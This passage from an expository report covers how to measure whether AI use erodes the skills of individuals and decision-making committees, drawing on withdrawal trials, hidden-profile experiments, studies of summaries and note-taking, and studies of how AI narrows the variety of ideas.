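The Polish interval excludes 1 and the Norwegian one includes it, but the two overlap between 0.76 and 0.89. A ratio of 0.8, which would mean a fall from 28% to about 24%, is compatible with both. The lower end of the Norwegian interval would mean a fall of about five points among experienced doctors. A rough test of the difference between the two ratios gives a p-value of about 0.07, just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. The Norwegian result is therefore weak evidence that AI does no harm, though it makes a large lasting loss less likely.

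The results for less experienced doctors are harder to interpret. Their rate seems to have been higher after the AI phase than before it, but three doctors with below-average rates did only 56 examinations between them in the last phase. After adjusting for who did each examination, the odds ratio is 1.03. These doctors also had about 17 months to gain experience between the two unaided phases. They might have improved more without AI, but the trial had no control arm, so it cannot show whether they would have.

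Both studies could be right. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that AI may affect doctors only while they are still using it in other examinations, and that the effect fades once they stop. The Norwegian measure also excludes growths smaller than 5 millimetres. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) describes a randomised trial in which AI mainly helped doctors find smaller adenomas, including those of 5 millimetres or less. If doctors come to rely on AI to find the smallest ones, the Norwegian measure would not show a decline in their ability to find them without it. Sánchez concludes that the clinical evidence cannot yet establish how large or lasting such effects are.

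Testing committee members while they still use AI in most rounds shows how they would cope if it failed unexpectedly, whereas testing them three months after the AI is removed shows whether they have recovered any lost ability to decide without it.

### Outages and bans

Organisations seldom agree to give up a useful tool for research, but they sometimes lose access to one for other reasons. In spring 2023, Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT for about four weeks. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024), in *Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, used the ban to study programmers' activity on the code-sharing site GitHub. For a short time after the ban, less experienced users in Italy produced more and better work, while experienced users became less productive on routine tasks.

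A method called difference-in-differences compares the change among people affected by an event with the change among people it did not affect. Suppose an AI outage affects half of a funder's panels. The affected panels fall from 78 points to 57, while the others fall from 78 to 77 because the applications are slightly harder. The outage therefore lowered the affected panels' scores by 21 − 1 = 20 points.

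Those 20 points are a withdrawal drop, because the comparison panels still have their AI. Measuring the net loss would require a third set of panels that had never used it. The Italian result has the same limit. Experienced programmers may have slowed down on routine tasks because ChatGPT had been doing part of that work, even if their skill had not changed. Less experienced programmers did better without it, the opposite of a withdrawal drop. ChatGPT had been public for only about four months when the ban began, which left little time for an established skill to decay.

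An outage also causes other problems, as people lose files, miss deadlines or put off work until the system returns. During a ban, some people will find a way round it. A four-hour failure on the morning of a committee meeting would mostly show how well the members improvise. A longer outage would be more informative, provided the funder had already scored the panels' earlier decisions. Outages can at least involve real groups doing real work, which short online trials rarely do.

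### From individuals to groups

No study appears to have taken AI away from intact groups after months of use and compared them with similar groups that had never had it. All the results so far in this section come from testing people individually.

One experiment put people into groups with AI but tested the after-effects on individuals. Yan, Han and colleagues (2025), in *The Social Blindspot in Human–AI Collaboration*, had 905 people do a task alone, discuss it for ten minutes in a three-member text chat, then do it again alone. In some chats, one or two of the members were AI systems posing as people, some supportive and others contrarian. Participants were not told about the AI and correctly identified an AI teammate only 31% of the time.

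In groups of two people and one AI, a contrarian AI teammate lowered independent raters' scores for discussion quality by 0.86 standard deviations compared with all-human groups, while a supportive one raised them by 0.59. Contrarian AI also made people feel less safe speaking up. Yet on a task with an expert answer, ranking items by their usefulness after a plane crash in the snow, people who had talked to one contrarian AI then improved more on their own than people from all-human groups.

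Yan and colleagues measured discussion while the AI was present and individual performance after it was removed. A group withdrawal test would also need the people to meet again without the AI and make a decision together. That would show whether they had picked up a habit of challenging one another or had come to leave that to the AI. The test would work only in groups with at least two human members, and a ten-minute session with an AI would still reveal little about the effects of working with one for a year.

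A proper trial would start with committees that already work together. The evaluator scores each committee without AI, then randomly assigns some to use AI in their real work. After an agreed number of rounds, she scores those committees once with AI, then switches it off and gives all the committees the same unaided test. The difference in unaided scores between the AI committees and the others estimates the net loss. The withdrawal drop is how far the AI committees' scores fall when the AI is switched off. Testing again some weeks later would show how fast they recover.

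A funder that refuses to keep AI from half of its committees could introduce it in stages and draw lots for the order. The committees still waiting would serve as the control group. The comparison has to happen before the last committees get the AI, so this works only if the rollout is slow.

### How many groups a trial needs

The committee makes the decision, so the evaluator has to count committees rather than members. An arm with 70 committees of seven has 490 members, but only 70 results if each committee makes one choice. Counting each member as a separate result would make the trial seem able to detect a gap of 9 points, when it can detect only a gap of about 23.

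Suppose each committee gets one decision right or wrong. Let p₁ be the share of control committees that get it right and p₂ the share of committees that used AI. The number needed in each arm is approximately

n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The figure 7.84 comes from two conventional choices. One is a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is no difference. The other is 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists. For a fall from 60% correct to 50%,

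n = 7.84 × (0.24 + 0.25) / 0.01 ≈ 384

| Fall in correct decisions | Committees per arm | People in total, seven per committee |
|---|---|---|
| 60% to 55% | 1,529 | 21,406 |
| 60% to 50% | 384 | 5,376 |
| 60% to 45% | 170 | 2,380 |
| 60% to 40% | 94 | 1,316 |
| 60% to 37% | 70 | 980 |

Detecting a loss half as large takes roughly four times as many committees. Few funders could provide 768 committees, so a null result from this kind of trial would usually be weak evidence that there was no loss.

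Asking each committee for several decisions helps, but with diminishing returns, because a good committee tends to do well on all of them. Statisticians describe this similarity with a number ρ between 0 and 1. With k decisions per committee, the number needed becomes

n × [1 + (k − 1)ρ] / k

If ρ is 0.2 and each committee makes ten decisions, the study needs about 108 committees per arm instead of 384. Adding more decisions per committee can't reduce that number below 77.

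Graded scores help more, since a right-or-wrong result throws away most of the information about how well a committee did. On the 100-point scale used for the grant committee, suppose that scores have a standard deviation of 10 points between committees. Detecting a net loss of 7 points then takes

2 × 7.84 × (10 / 7)² = 32

committees per arm. The scores from before the trial can reduce this further. If they have a correlation of 0.7 with the later scores, adjusting for them roughly halves the requirement, to about 16 or 17 per arm. A large funder, or several working together, could manage that. The calculation depends heavily on the assumed spread of scores, so the evaluator should measure it in a pilot.

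The colonoscopy studies have a milder version of the same problem. They include thousands of examinations, but only 19 doctors took part in one study and 13 in the other. More examinations give a better estimate for each of those doctors but are much less useful for drawing conclusions about doctors elsewhere.

Recruiting more groups will not by itself fill the gap in the evidence. Yan and colleagues assembled 572 groups online in about a month, but their members were strangers who met for ten minutes. Committees that have worked together for years are much harder to recruit and keep together. If each member has a 10% chance of leaving during the trial, about 48% of seven-person committees will finish with the same people. The evaluator should decide in advance how to analyze the committees that lose members. Dropping them would exclude the committees most likely to lose ability through turnover,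 so she should probably keep them in the main analysis and report the unchanged committees separately.

### Running the test on real committees

People can remember their answers if they take the same test twice, so the evaluator needs parallel forms, which are different tests of equal difficulty. For the grant committee, these could be two sets of forty old applications that experts have already ranked. She can try both on committees outside the trial to check that scores are similar. Then half the committees in each arm take set A first and the other half take set B first, so any remaining difference in difficulty affects both arms equally. Cruces and colleagues similarly set their business problem in a café, a food delivery service and an appliance shop.

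The forms also have to cover the right abilities. Margondai and colleagues cite aviation research in which pilots who relied on automation mostly kept their hand-flying skills but got worse at diagnosing failures and deciding what to do next. A test that uses only a scoring sheet would miss a similar decline in committee members, who might still be able to fill in the sheet but struggle to decide between two good applications with opposite weaknesses.

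Each unaided test also gives a committee practice at deciding without AI, so testing the AI committees every month to track a decline in their ability may prevent that decline. One solution is to test different committees at different times, so that each takes only two or three tests. This requires more committees, but it shows more clearly how quickly a loss develops.

Exposure is better counted in uses than in months. The 19 Polish doctors each did an average of about 39 AI-assisted examinations in the period that the researchers analysed. A grant committee with four rounds a year would use AI to rank 160 applications but let it set only four agendas. The committee might get worse at comparing applications long before it gets any worse at setting an agenda. The evaluator also needs records of use, because some committees will hardly use the AI they receive. In the Argentine experiment,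 16% of the people who had the assistant never used it on the task.

Hidden AI use in the control arm may be the hardest problem. Cruces and colleagues told people not to seek outside help, recorded whether they left the page, and saved a copy of their answers every minute. They estimated that 13% of the control arm had used AI anyway, based on direct traces such as pasted chatbot text and on sudden jumps in the length of answers.

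Secret AI use would be a bigger problem in groups. If each member of a control committee has a 13% chance of secretly using AI, and members decide independently, 62% of seven-person committees will include at least one member who does. One member who brings an AI-written comparison to the meeting can influence everyone's decision.

The measured effect shrinks when people in the control arm secretly use AI or people in the AI arm don't use it. In Argentina, 84% of the AI arm and 13% of the control arm used AI, a difference of 71 percentage points. If committees differed in AI use by the same amount, a true net loss of 7 points would show up as about 5, and detecting it would take about twice as many committees as if every committee followed its assignment.

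Nobody can watch the control committees for a whole year, but the evaluator can use anonymous surveys to estimate how much AI they use. It is easier to keep AI out of the final test, because the evaluator can put the members in a room with paper copies of the applications and ask them to leave their phones and laptops outside.

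## Scoring how a group pools and summarises its information

Scoring the committee's decision shows how well it did without its AI, but not where it went wrong. The member who knows about the closed clinics may have kept quiet, or she may have mentioned them without changing anyone's mind. To tell these failures apart, an evaluator needs to know beforehand which member holds which fact.

### The hidden profile

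In a hidden profile, a group can find the best option only by combining facts that different members hold. Stasser and Titus (1985), in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, had students meet in groups of four to choose the best of three imaginary candidates for student president. Candidate A had eight good points and four bad ones, while each of his rivals had four good and four bad. In 18 groups, every member read all the points about every candidate, and 83% of these groups chose A. In 38 other groups, each member read all of A's bad points but only two of his good ones. The four members still had all eight good points between them, but only 18% of these groups chose him.

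Discussion didn't correct the students' one-sided information. In groups whose papers favoured Candidate B, his support rose from 61% before the discussion to 75% after it. The students also wrote down what they remembered about the candidates before and after the discussion. Afterwards they recalled more of the winner's good points, which in most groups everybody had already read, but not significantly more of his bad points, most of which would have been new to them.

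Stasser and Titus suggest that people argue for the option they already prefer, and that a fact is more likely to come up when more people know it. Simple arithmetic accounts for part of this. Suppose each member mentions any fact he or she knows with probability q, independently of the others. A group of n people then hears a fact that everybody knows with probability

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

but hears a fact that only one person knows with probability q. For the seven-member grant committee, if q is 0.3, those chances are 92% and 30%.

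Suppose the members speak up less after a year of using AI, and q falls to 0.2. The chance of hearing a shared fact drops only to 79%, but the chance of hearing a private one drops by a third, to 20%. Someone listening to the meeting might think the discussion was nearly as thorough as before, but the decision could still suffer. In *Information pooling*, Winquist and Larson (1998) found that only the amount of private information discussed affected the quality of groups' decisions.

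Hidden-profile tasks are hard for groups even without AI. *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing* cites a review of 65 studies by Lu and colleagues, in which groups were eight times less likely to reach the best decision when the facts were split among members than when every member had all of them. A perfect score is therefore an unrealistic standard for the grant committee.

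Poor discussion may not be the main reason groups miss the best option. In the experiment in *Information Exchange in Group Decision Making*, groups usually missed it even though members had a financial incentive to find it. Most failures came from misremembered facts. Members can correct someone who misremembers a fact they all read, but not one that only she read. An evaluator who wants to test discussion should therefore let members keep their written information in front of them and test their memory separately.

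### A small hidden profile for the grant committee

Stasser and Titus illustrate the problem with seven facts favouring one option and four favouring another, divided among three people. A similar example for the grant committee has twelve facts. Suppose the committee has money left for one project and must choose between a study of crop disease and a study of flood warnings.

| Example of a fact | Who knows it | Project it favours | Number of such facts |
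|---|---|---|---|
| The crop team has finished its earlier projects on time | All seven members | Crop | 4 |
| Better flood warnings would help three towns | All seven members | Flood | 1 |
| The river agency will supply its data free | One member | Flood | 7, one for each member |

Each member knows four facts that favour the crop project and two that favour the flood project, so all seven will probably arrive preferring the crop project. Together they know eight facts that favour the flood project and only four that favour the crop project.

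Counting facts makes sense only if they matter about equally. The evaluator can ask outsiders to rate them first, as Stasser and Titus did with the candidates' qualities. Even then, the "best" option is only the one the committee's combined information supports.

She can then calculate three scores:

decision score = 1 for the flood project, 0 for the crop project

share voiced = private facts that somebody mentioned / all private facts

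share used = private facts that counted towards the decision / all private facts

To measure the share of private facts voiced, two people can count them separately from a recording and compare their counts. The share used is harder to measure, because nobody can see which facts changed a member's mind. The simplest method is to have the committee write down its reasons before leaving the room, then count the private facts among them. People sometimes give reasons they did not act on, so the evaluator should also check whether the decision fits the facts the committee heard.

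Suppose two committees both choose the crop project, and both mention all five shared facts.

| | First committee | Second committee |
|---|---|---|
| Private facts voiced | 2 of 7 (29%) | 5 of 7 (71%) |
| Facts heard for flood and for crop | 3 and 4 | 6 and 4 |
| Private facts used | 1 of 7 (14%) | 1 of 7 (14%) |
| Decision score | 0 | 0 |

The first committee chose reasonably given what it heard, so its main problem was that members kept facts to themselves. The second heard enough to choose the flood project but gave most of the new facts little weight. A likely reason is that people judge information in a way that fits their initial preference (Greitemeyer and Schulz-Hardt, 2003).

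The flood project comes out ahead only if the committee hears at least four private facts. If members voiced two instead of one, the share voiced would double, but the wrong project would still be ahead. Scoring only decisions could therefore miss an improvement or decline in how members share information.

The evaluator should also record each member's preference before the meeting. In *Process gains in group decision making*, Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt use the average quality of members' choices before discussion to measure what a group could achieve without group process. These preferences also affect the outcome. In the 1985 experiment, every group that chose Candidate A despite the divided facts had at least two members who favoured him from the start. In *Group decision making in hidden profile situations*, Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues studied 135 groups of three and found that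 disagreement before discussion led to better decisions. If all seven committee members read the same AI comparison before they meet, they may lose some of that disagreement.

If the evaluator uses the task in a withdrawal test, they can estimate the net loss in pooling information as the difference between the share of information voiced by committees that have not used AI and the share voiced by committees that have.

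She can also use the task to test whether members still know who knows what. In half the cases, she gives the private fact about the budget to the member everyone regards as the budget expert, and in the other half she gives it to somebody else. A committee with good transactive memory should do better when the expert has the fact, because the others will think to ask him. If committees that have used AI benefit less from this than committees that haven't, they have probably lost some of their knowledge of who knows what.

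### Two experiments with AI in the discussion

*Bringing Everyone to the Table* (Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an AI facilitator helps groups solve a hidden profile. The study put 1,475 people into 281 groups, each with five decision-makers. Each group had ten minutes in a text chat to choose one of three imaginary cities for a sporting event. The best city had six more good points than bad, and the runner-up had two more. But each member saw only some of the facts, and those facts always made the runner-up look best.

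The researchers randomly assigned groups to one of four conditions: no help, a single message asking members to share what they knew, a sixth participant as facilitator, or GPT-4o as facilitator. Neither facilitator had any facts about the cities. GPT-4o posted a message every 90 seconds, often to ask a quiet member to contribute.

| Help | Every member added a new fact | Facts voiced favoured the best city | Group chose the best city |
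|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39% | 60% | 31% |
| One message | 44% | 48% | 21% |
| Human facilitator | 47% | 47% | 30% |
| AI facilitator | 61% | 63% | 23% |

Groups with the AI facilitator mentioned 2.9 more of the 30 facts than groups with no help. The single message and the human facilitator made no significant difference. The human facilitators were ordinary participants, so the result is weak evidence of how the AI compares with a professional. The AI addressed a member directly in 68% of its messages, compared with 25% for the human facilitators, which may be why more people contributed.

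The extra facts did not produce better decisions. The differences among the four rates in the last column could be due to chance. A rough 95% confidence interval for the AI's effect, compared with no help, runs from 23 percentage points worse to 6 better. A large benefit from this facilitator is therefore unlikely, but it used GPT-4o, which is well behind the models of late 2026.

Most of the problem seems to be how groups used what they heard. In 63% of the groups with an AI facilitator, the facts mentioned pointed to the best city, but only 23% of the groups chose it. Across all conditions, each extra point for the best city went with about 48% higher odds of choosing it over the runner-up, and each extra point for the runner-up went with about 52% lower odds. Groups therefore seem to have given more weight to facts about the city they first preferred. These are associations, because groups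 decided what to mention. The main measure also counted shared and private facts together, so it can't show how much of the increase came from the private facts that the group most needed.

In *How Can Teams Benefit From AI Team Members?*, Zercher, Jussupow and colleagues (2025) instead gave the AI facts of its own. 215 students in 81 teams chose a pilot for an airline from four candidates. The best candidate had seven good qualities and three bad ones, while each of the others had four good and six bad. The teams had ten minutes to memorise their information, then talked face to face for up to half an hour.

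Some teams had three people and no AI. Others had three people and a chatbot, based on GPT-3.5, that had all the facts. The remaining teams had two people and a chatbot that had only the facts the third person would have had. Nobody told the teams how much of the information the chatbot had.

| Team | Shared facts voiced | Private facts voiced | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three people, no AI | 58% | 39% | 28.0% (7 of 25) |
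| Three people, AI with all the facts | 82% | 79% | 67.9% (19 of 28) |
| Two people, AI with some of the facts | 86% | 58% | 28.6% (8 of 28) |

With four candidates, guessing would be right 25% of the time. Teams whose AI held all the facts did far better than that, but teams whose AI held only some of them, and teams without an AI, did barely better. Having an AI with only some of the facts led teams to mention more private facts than teams without an AI did, but it hardly changed how often they chose correctly. The eight teams in that condition that chose correctly each included someone who had preferred the right candidate before the discussion.

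Zercher and colleagues also calculate how far the discussion favours shared facts:

bias = share of shared facts voiced / (share of shared facts voiced + share of private facts voiced)

A ratio of 50% means no bias. For people without AI, the ratio is 58 / (58 + 39), or about 60%. It is also about 60% for teams whose AI held some of the facts, even though they voiced 50% more private facts than people without AI did. The ratio doesn't show that increase because they voiced more shared facts too. An evaluator should report the percentages of shared and private facts voiced as well as the ratio.

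The chatbot with all the facts may have improved teams' decisions without improving their discussions much. It would recommend the best candidate, so a team could succeed by taking its advice. Teams also did better if they had the chatbot list all its information. Of the 22 that did, 18 chose correctly, compared with one of the other six. Teams decided whether to ask for this list, so some of the gap may be because more careful teams were more likely to ask. The chatbot with partial information recommended a wrong candidate. Teams often rejected this advice but usually still chose wrongly.

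A grant committee's AI would seldom have all the facts. It can read the applications, but it has no information about the closed clinics unless a member provides it or it is in a file the AI can access. The condition in which the AI had partial information is therefore probably closer to ordinary committee work, although those teams also had one fewer person.

Both experiments measured performance while the AI was present, so they cannot show whether a group that relies on an AI to call on quiet members stops calling on them itself. To find out, researchers would have to remove the AI after many meetings and count how many members still contributed.

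### How an accurate summary can reverse a decision

If the AI summarises the discussion or the applications, it has to leave something out. Suppose it reduces the twelve facts about the crop and flood projects to six. If it keeps four facts for the flood project and two for the crop project, the flood project still leads by two to one, as in the full list. If it keeps all four facts for the crop project and only two for the flood project, the lead reverses, even though this summary is the same length and also contains no false sentences.

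An AI could produce the misleading version by following a sensible rule, such as keeping the points that most members made. Those points are the shared facts, and most of them favour the crop project. Checking each sentence against the applications would find no errors, so the evaluator also has to count the facts for each option in the full file and in the summary, and compare the balance.

Imel, Charradi and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in *Rare, Relevant, and Still Wrong* with a set of tasks called CrossProfile. The group members and the readers who made the final decisions were all language models, so the results are not evidence about how people respond to summaries. In one task, four AI agents help a hospital choose a scanner supplier. One supplier has passed every safety inspection but took nine days to answer urgent repair calls. A summary that mentions only the inspections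 is accurate but makes the supplier look better than it is.

In the main experiments, each agent stated all the facts it held. The researchers then kept only some of the statements and had another copy of the model decide from those alone. They varied which facts all the agents held and which only one agent held, without changing the facts themselves.

One rule kept the facts that the fewest agents had stated. It led to the right choice 90% to 97% of the time when the useful facts were private and the misleading ones shared, as in a classic hidden profile, but only 18% to 40% of the time when the reverse was true. Averaged over all arrangements of the facts, the rule was no better than keeping facts at random.

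Keeping the facts most relevant to the decision worked better on average, but in the classic arrangement it did 20 to 32 points worse than keeping the rarest facts, because misleading facts can be relevant too. The balance of the remaining facts mattered more than the rule that selected them. With one model, accuracy was 13.5% when the remaining facts favoured the wrong option by two, 76% when they favoured the right one by two, and 96% when they favoured the right one by four or more.

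A further problem was that the notes recorded which agents had stated each fact, and removing those labels raised accuracy in the classic arrangement by 13 to 24 points. The models apparently gave more weight to facts that many agents had repeated, even though the researchers had simply given those facts to every agent. *Metacognitive Myopia in Hidden-Profile Tasks* argues that people also fail to correct for repetition, so minutes that say "several members noted" may similarly mislead a committee.

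When the agents talked freely, they seldom mentioned their private facts. The reader then did worse with the full transcript than with no notes. No method of summarising can recover a fact that nobody mentioned, so evaluators need to measure the share of private facts mentioned before attributing a poor result to the summary.

Two of the four models were small ones from 2024, and stronger models or human readers might ask what was missing. But the point about balance applies however intelligent the reader is, because a one-sided summary gives one-sided evidence to anyone who has nothing else to go on.

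CrossProfile also exposes a weakness in the classic hidden profile as a test for people. A committee could learn that the private facts always point to the right answer and do well simply by trusting them. The evaluator should therefore include some cases in which the private facts are misleading and the shared facts are more reliable. A committee that does well on both kinds of case is more likely to be weighing the evidence.

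Summaries can misrepresent a group's opinions as well as its evidence. Cho, Zachry and McDonald (2026) argue in *How Much Can AI Understand?* that a selective summary of a discussion can leave out minority views and create a false consensus. The group may then act on an agreement it never reached. They draw on studies of how experienced Wikipedia editors make sense of discussions, but do not measure how often this happens. They recommend linking each part of a summary to the original record. The same risk applies to minutes of a grant meeting and to AI summaries of public consultations.

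### Meeting notes and memory

AI notes may also affect what members remember. Chen, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *More AI Assistance Reduces Cognitive Engagement*, tested 30 university students who had said they found note-taking difficult. The students watched three lectures of about ten minutes each, using a different tool for each. One tool wrote structured notes every couple of minutes, another gave short summaries to build notes from, and the third gave only a transcript. The students then answered five questions without their notes.

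Students scored lowest after using the automatic notes and highest after building notes from the short summaries. They still preferred the automatic notes, mainly because these took less effort. The transcript did not produce the best scores, so less help is not always better. Every student had some AI help in every lecture, so the experiment cannot show whether automatic notes are worse than notes taken without AI. It also tested individuals listening to a lecture, whereas committee members have to listen and argue at the same time.

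A study of real conversations, *MeetMap* (Chen, Yap and colleagues, 2025), points in a similar direction. Ten pairs of people made decisions in half-hour online meetings. With one tool, the AI summarised what people said and the pair arranged the summaries into a diagram. With another, the AI drew the diagram too. People said that building the diagram themselves helped them understand the conversation, while the AI's version was useful for reviewing the meeting afterwards. This is weaker evidence because it reports people's opinions about their understanding rather than their scores on a memory test.

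Kreijkes, Kewenig and colleagues (2025) ran a randomised experiment in secondary schools for *Effects of LLM Use and Note-Taking On Reading Comprehension and Memory*. They concluded that taking notes helps long-term understanding and memory, while a language model may help pupils understand a text at first. Similarly, a committee may easily follow an AI summary during a meeting but remember little of it when a rejected applicant appeals a month later.

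People also lose track of where ideas came from. In *The AI Memory Gap* (Zindulka, Goller and colleagues, 2025), 184 people produced and developed ideas, some with a chatbot and some without. A week later, they were less likely to remember correctly whether they had used AI for an idea if they had used it. A committee member could argue for a criterion that the AI suggested while believing that it came from her colleagues.

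### Testing a group that relies on summaries

The evaluator can check whether the committee still knows its material by testing what members remember, whether they can trace claims to their source, and how they decide from the full file. She should use old applications that experts have ranked, and list the important facts for and against each one before the test.

For the memory test, members read the material in their usual way and then put it away. Each member writes down, alone, everything they remember about each application. They do this again after the discussion, as the students did in 1985. The evaluator counts favourable and unfavourable facts separately, because a member who remembers ten strengths and no weaknesses has a poor basis for judging.

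She also needs to count how many different facts the seven members remember between them. Suppose each member remembers six of the twelve facts about the crop and flood projects. If they all read the full file and each remembers a random half, together they will remember nearly all twelve. If they all read the same six-fact summary, they will remember only those six. The average member scores 50% in both cases, but the second committee as a whole remembers about half as many facts.

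Members can then check their notes and correct their answers, as Chen, Ruan and colleagues had their students do. If the score recovers, the information was still available in the notes. That is a smaller problem than losing it altogether, although members may not think to look up a fact they have forgotten exists.

To test source tracing, the evaluator gives members ten claims from a summary and asks them to find the passage behind each one in the original application. The claim "the pilot was successful" might lead to a sentence saying that it succeeded in one village out of three. She records how many passages members find, how long they take and whether they notice missing qualifications like this one. If the usual software links claims to the original, she can run the test with and without the links, because a committee might trace every claim with them and very few without. She also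 asks members whether each claim from the discussion came from an application, a colleague or the AI, and checks their answers against the record.

A committee could pass the tracing test and still rely on a one-sided summary, because tracing only covers the claims that the summary includes. Planting false claims would test whether members notice errors, but it would not reveal that the summary is one-sided. The evaluator therefore also has to compare decisions made from the full file with those made from the summary.

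She gives each committee some cases as full applications and others as printed summaries, chosen by lot. No committee should see the same case both ways, because members who read the summary first may form a preference and then interpret the full application to fit it. The committees also need enough time to read the full applications, or the test will mostly measure reading speed.

Committees that never used AI should take the same test. The results might look like this on the 100-point scale, with hypothetical figures.

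| Committees | Score from full applications | Score from summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Used AI for a year | 57 | 61 |
| Never used AI | 64 | 66 |

The committees that used AI are 7 points behind when they work from full applications and 5 points behind with summaries. Difficulty with long documents can therefore explain only about 2 points of the loss. The other 5 points remain even when someone else has summarised the applications, so they probably come from how members judge or discuss the evidence. If the gap had disappeared with summaries, the obvious remedy would be practice at reading full applications.

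The evaluator should look separately at cases in which the summary and the full file support different projects, because these matter most and an average can hide them. A committee that sees only the summary will usually get these cases wrong, however good its judgement. If they are common, the summaries need fixing. But if the committee also gets them wrong when it has the full file, better summaries will not restore its ability to decide without them.

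## Testing whether a group can set its agenda and produce its own options

A committee can judge evidence well and still choose badly if someone else has decided what it votes on. The tests described so far give members both the question and the options, so they cannot show whether the committee could still come up with them itself.

### Why the agenda carries power

Suppose three members of the grant committee must decide how to spend this round's money. They can fully fund eight projects (A), fund twelve on smaller budgets (B), or fund six and keep the rest of the money for revised applications (C).

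| Member | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chair | A | B | C |
| Economist | B | C | A |
| Doctor | C | A | B |

Two of the committee's three members prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A, so every option loses to one of the others. The committee first votes between two options, then between the winner and the remaining one.

| First vote | Winner | Second vote | Final result |
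|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | A | A against C | C |
| B against C | B | B against A | A |
| A against C | C | C against B | B |

The option that waits for the second vote always wins, so whoever sets the order can pick the result.

Members who anticipate this can vote tactically, but the outcome still depends on the order of the votes. If the first vote is A against B, the chair knows that A would then lose to C, the option she likes least, so she votes for B instead, and B wins both votes. If everyone thinks ahead like this, C wins when the first vote is B against C, and A wins when it is A against C.

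Circular preferences like these are fairly rare. If each member were equally likely to hold any of the six possible rankings, they would arise in 12 of the 216 combinations, or about 6%. In the rest, one option beats both of the others, and members who vote honestly will choose it whatever the order of the votes.

But even that option cannot win if it isn't on the list. Suppose all three members would prefer to fund ten projects and have two of the teams share equipment, but neither the AI nor any member suggested it. The committee will choose something else, and the minutes won't show that the option they would have preferred was missing.

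Suppose outside experts rate every option they can think of, to measure how much a committee loses by choosing from a poor list. The best option gets 90 points, the best one on the committee's list gets 75, and the committee chooses one rated 70.

loss from the list = 90 − 75 = 15

loss from the choice = 75 − 70 = 5

A test that gives the committee a ready-made list can detect only the 5 points.

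### Measuring the options a group produces

The simplest measure is the number of distinct options. Two people who don't know which committee wrote a list count entries as one option if they would lead to the same decision. A long list can contain few distinct options. For example, when Terwiesch, Meincke and colleagues (2026), in *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity*, asked several AI models for products that students might buy, one model kept proposing desk organisers.

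A count does not show how different the options are. Software can estimate this by turning each option into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, which represents its meaning as a direction in space. The cosine similarity of two embeddings is 1 if they point the same way and close to 0 if the texts have little in common. The distance between options i and j, and the average distance D for a list of n options, are

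d(i, j) = 1 − cosine similarity of i and j

D = sum of d(i, j) over all pairs / [n(n − 1) / 2]

Terwiesch and colleagues illustrate similarity with a book holder, a laptop riser and a strap that attaches a water bottle to a backpack. The holder and the riser both make reading more comfortable, so they are close together. Suppose the distance between them is 0.2 and each is 0.8 from the strap. Then

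D = (0.2 + 0.8 + 0.8) / 3 = 0.6

A group that thought only of the riser and the strap would score 0.8. Average distance can therefore rise when a group has fewer ideas, so an evaluator should always report it with the count.

Embeddings also respond to writing style. To check for this, Terwiesch and colleagues had an AI rewrite all the ideas in the same style, and found that 80% to 90% of the difference in similarity between people's ideas and AI's remained. An evaluator can also rewrite the committees' lists in one style before comparing them.

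Another useful measure is overlap with the AI's own list:

overlap = options on both lists / options on the group's list

If a committee lists ten options and six are also on the AI's list, the overlap is 60%. Sensible people would have thought of some of those six anyway, so the overlap alone does not prove copying. If the overlap is 40% for committees that never saw the AI's list, only the 20-percentage-point difference is evidence that the AI influenced the first committee's options.

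The evaluator should also record who first proposed the option that won. She can't rely on members' memories or the minutes, because people forget which ideas came from AI and the minutes may be incomplete. In *Too Late to Prune*, Huang, Yu and colleagues (2026) logged everything that teams of three did while designing products with an AI assistant. Some of the AI's text went into the final proposals without appearing in the team's chat, because the assistant replied only to the member who had asked. The evaluator therefore needs the AI's logs as well as a recording of the meeting.

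A varied list of options can still be useless. In Terwiesch and colleagues' data, the student ideas least like any AI idea tended to appeal less to buyers. Experts should therefore also rate how good the options are, especially the best one on each list, since a committee can ignore the bad ones.

### Better single ideas from a narrower pool

In the best-known early experiment on AI and the variety of ideas, Doshi and Hauser (2024, *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*) gave some short-story writers plot ideas from a language model. Raters found those writers' stories more creative, but the stories were also more like one another. *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation* (Wan and Kalman, 2025) reports that similarity rose by 10.7% among writers who could see one AI idea and by 8.9% among those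 who could see five.

Wan and Kalman extended the experiment by giving writers plot ideas from ten AI personas with different backgrounds and tastes. The resulting stories were as varied as those people wrote without AI. Some of the narrowing therefore seems to come from giving everyone much the same ideas, as happens when seven committee members read the same AI-generated list.

Terwiesch and colleagues compared 200 product ideas from business students, collected in 2021, with 200 from GPT-4. College-age people said how likely they were to buy each product. Their answers implied an average purchase probability of 40% for the students' ideas and 46% or 49% for GPT-4's, depending on the prompt. GPT-4 produced 35 of the 40 best-rated ideas.

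GPT-4's ideas were also much more alike. To find out whether this was typical, Terwiesch and colleagues reanalysed data from three earlier studies together with their own. The table gives the average cosine similarity between ideas, so a higher number means less variety.

| Task | AI model | People's ideas | AI's ideas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Products for students | GPT-4 | 0.22 | 0.41 to 0.43 |
| Unmet needs in reusing materials | GPT-4 | 0.25 | 0.45 to 0.64 |
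| Solutions to those needs | GPT-4 | 0.38 | 0.56 to 0.68 |
| Consequences of an unlikely event | GPT-4 | 0.11 | 0.27 |
| Unusual uses for an object | GPT-3 | 0.17 | 0.19 |

AI's ideas were more alike in all five datasets. The pooled difference was 0.09, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.04 to 0.14.

These figures mostly compare AI working alone with people working alone. They suggest how narrow a committee's list would be if it adopted the AI's list unchanged, but not what happens when members add their own ideas. The models are also old. On a scale where higher scores mean more variety, the students scored 0.77, the March 2023 version of GPT-4 scored 0.59, and two later models scored 0.75 and 0.76. A mix of ideas from four companies' models was not significantly less varied than the students' ideas. The newest model tested dates from early 2025, so the best models of late 2026 may well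 have closed the gap.

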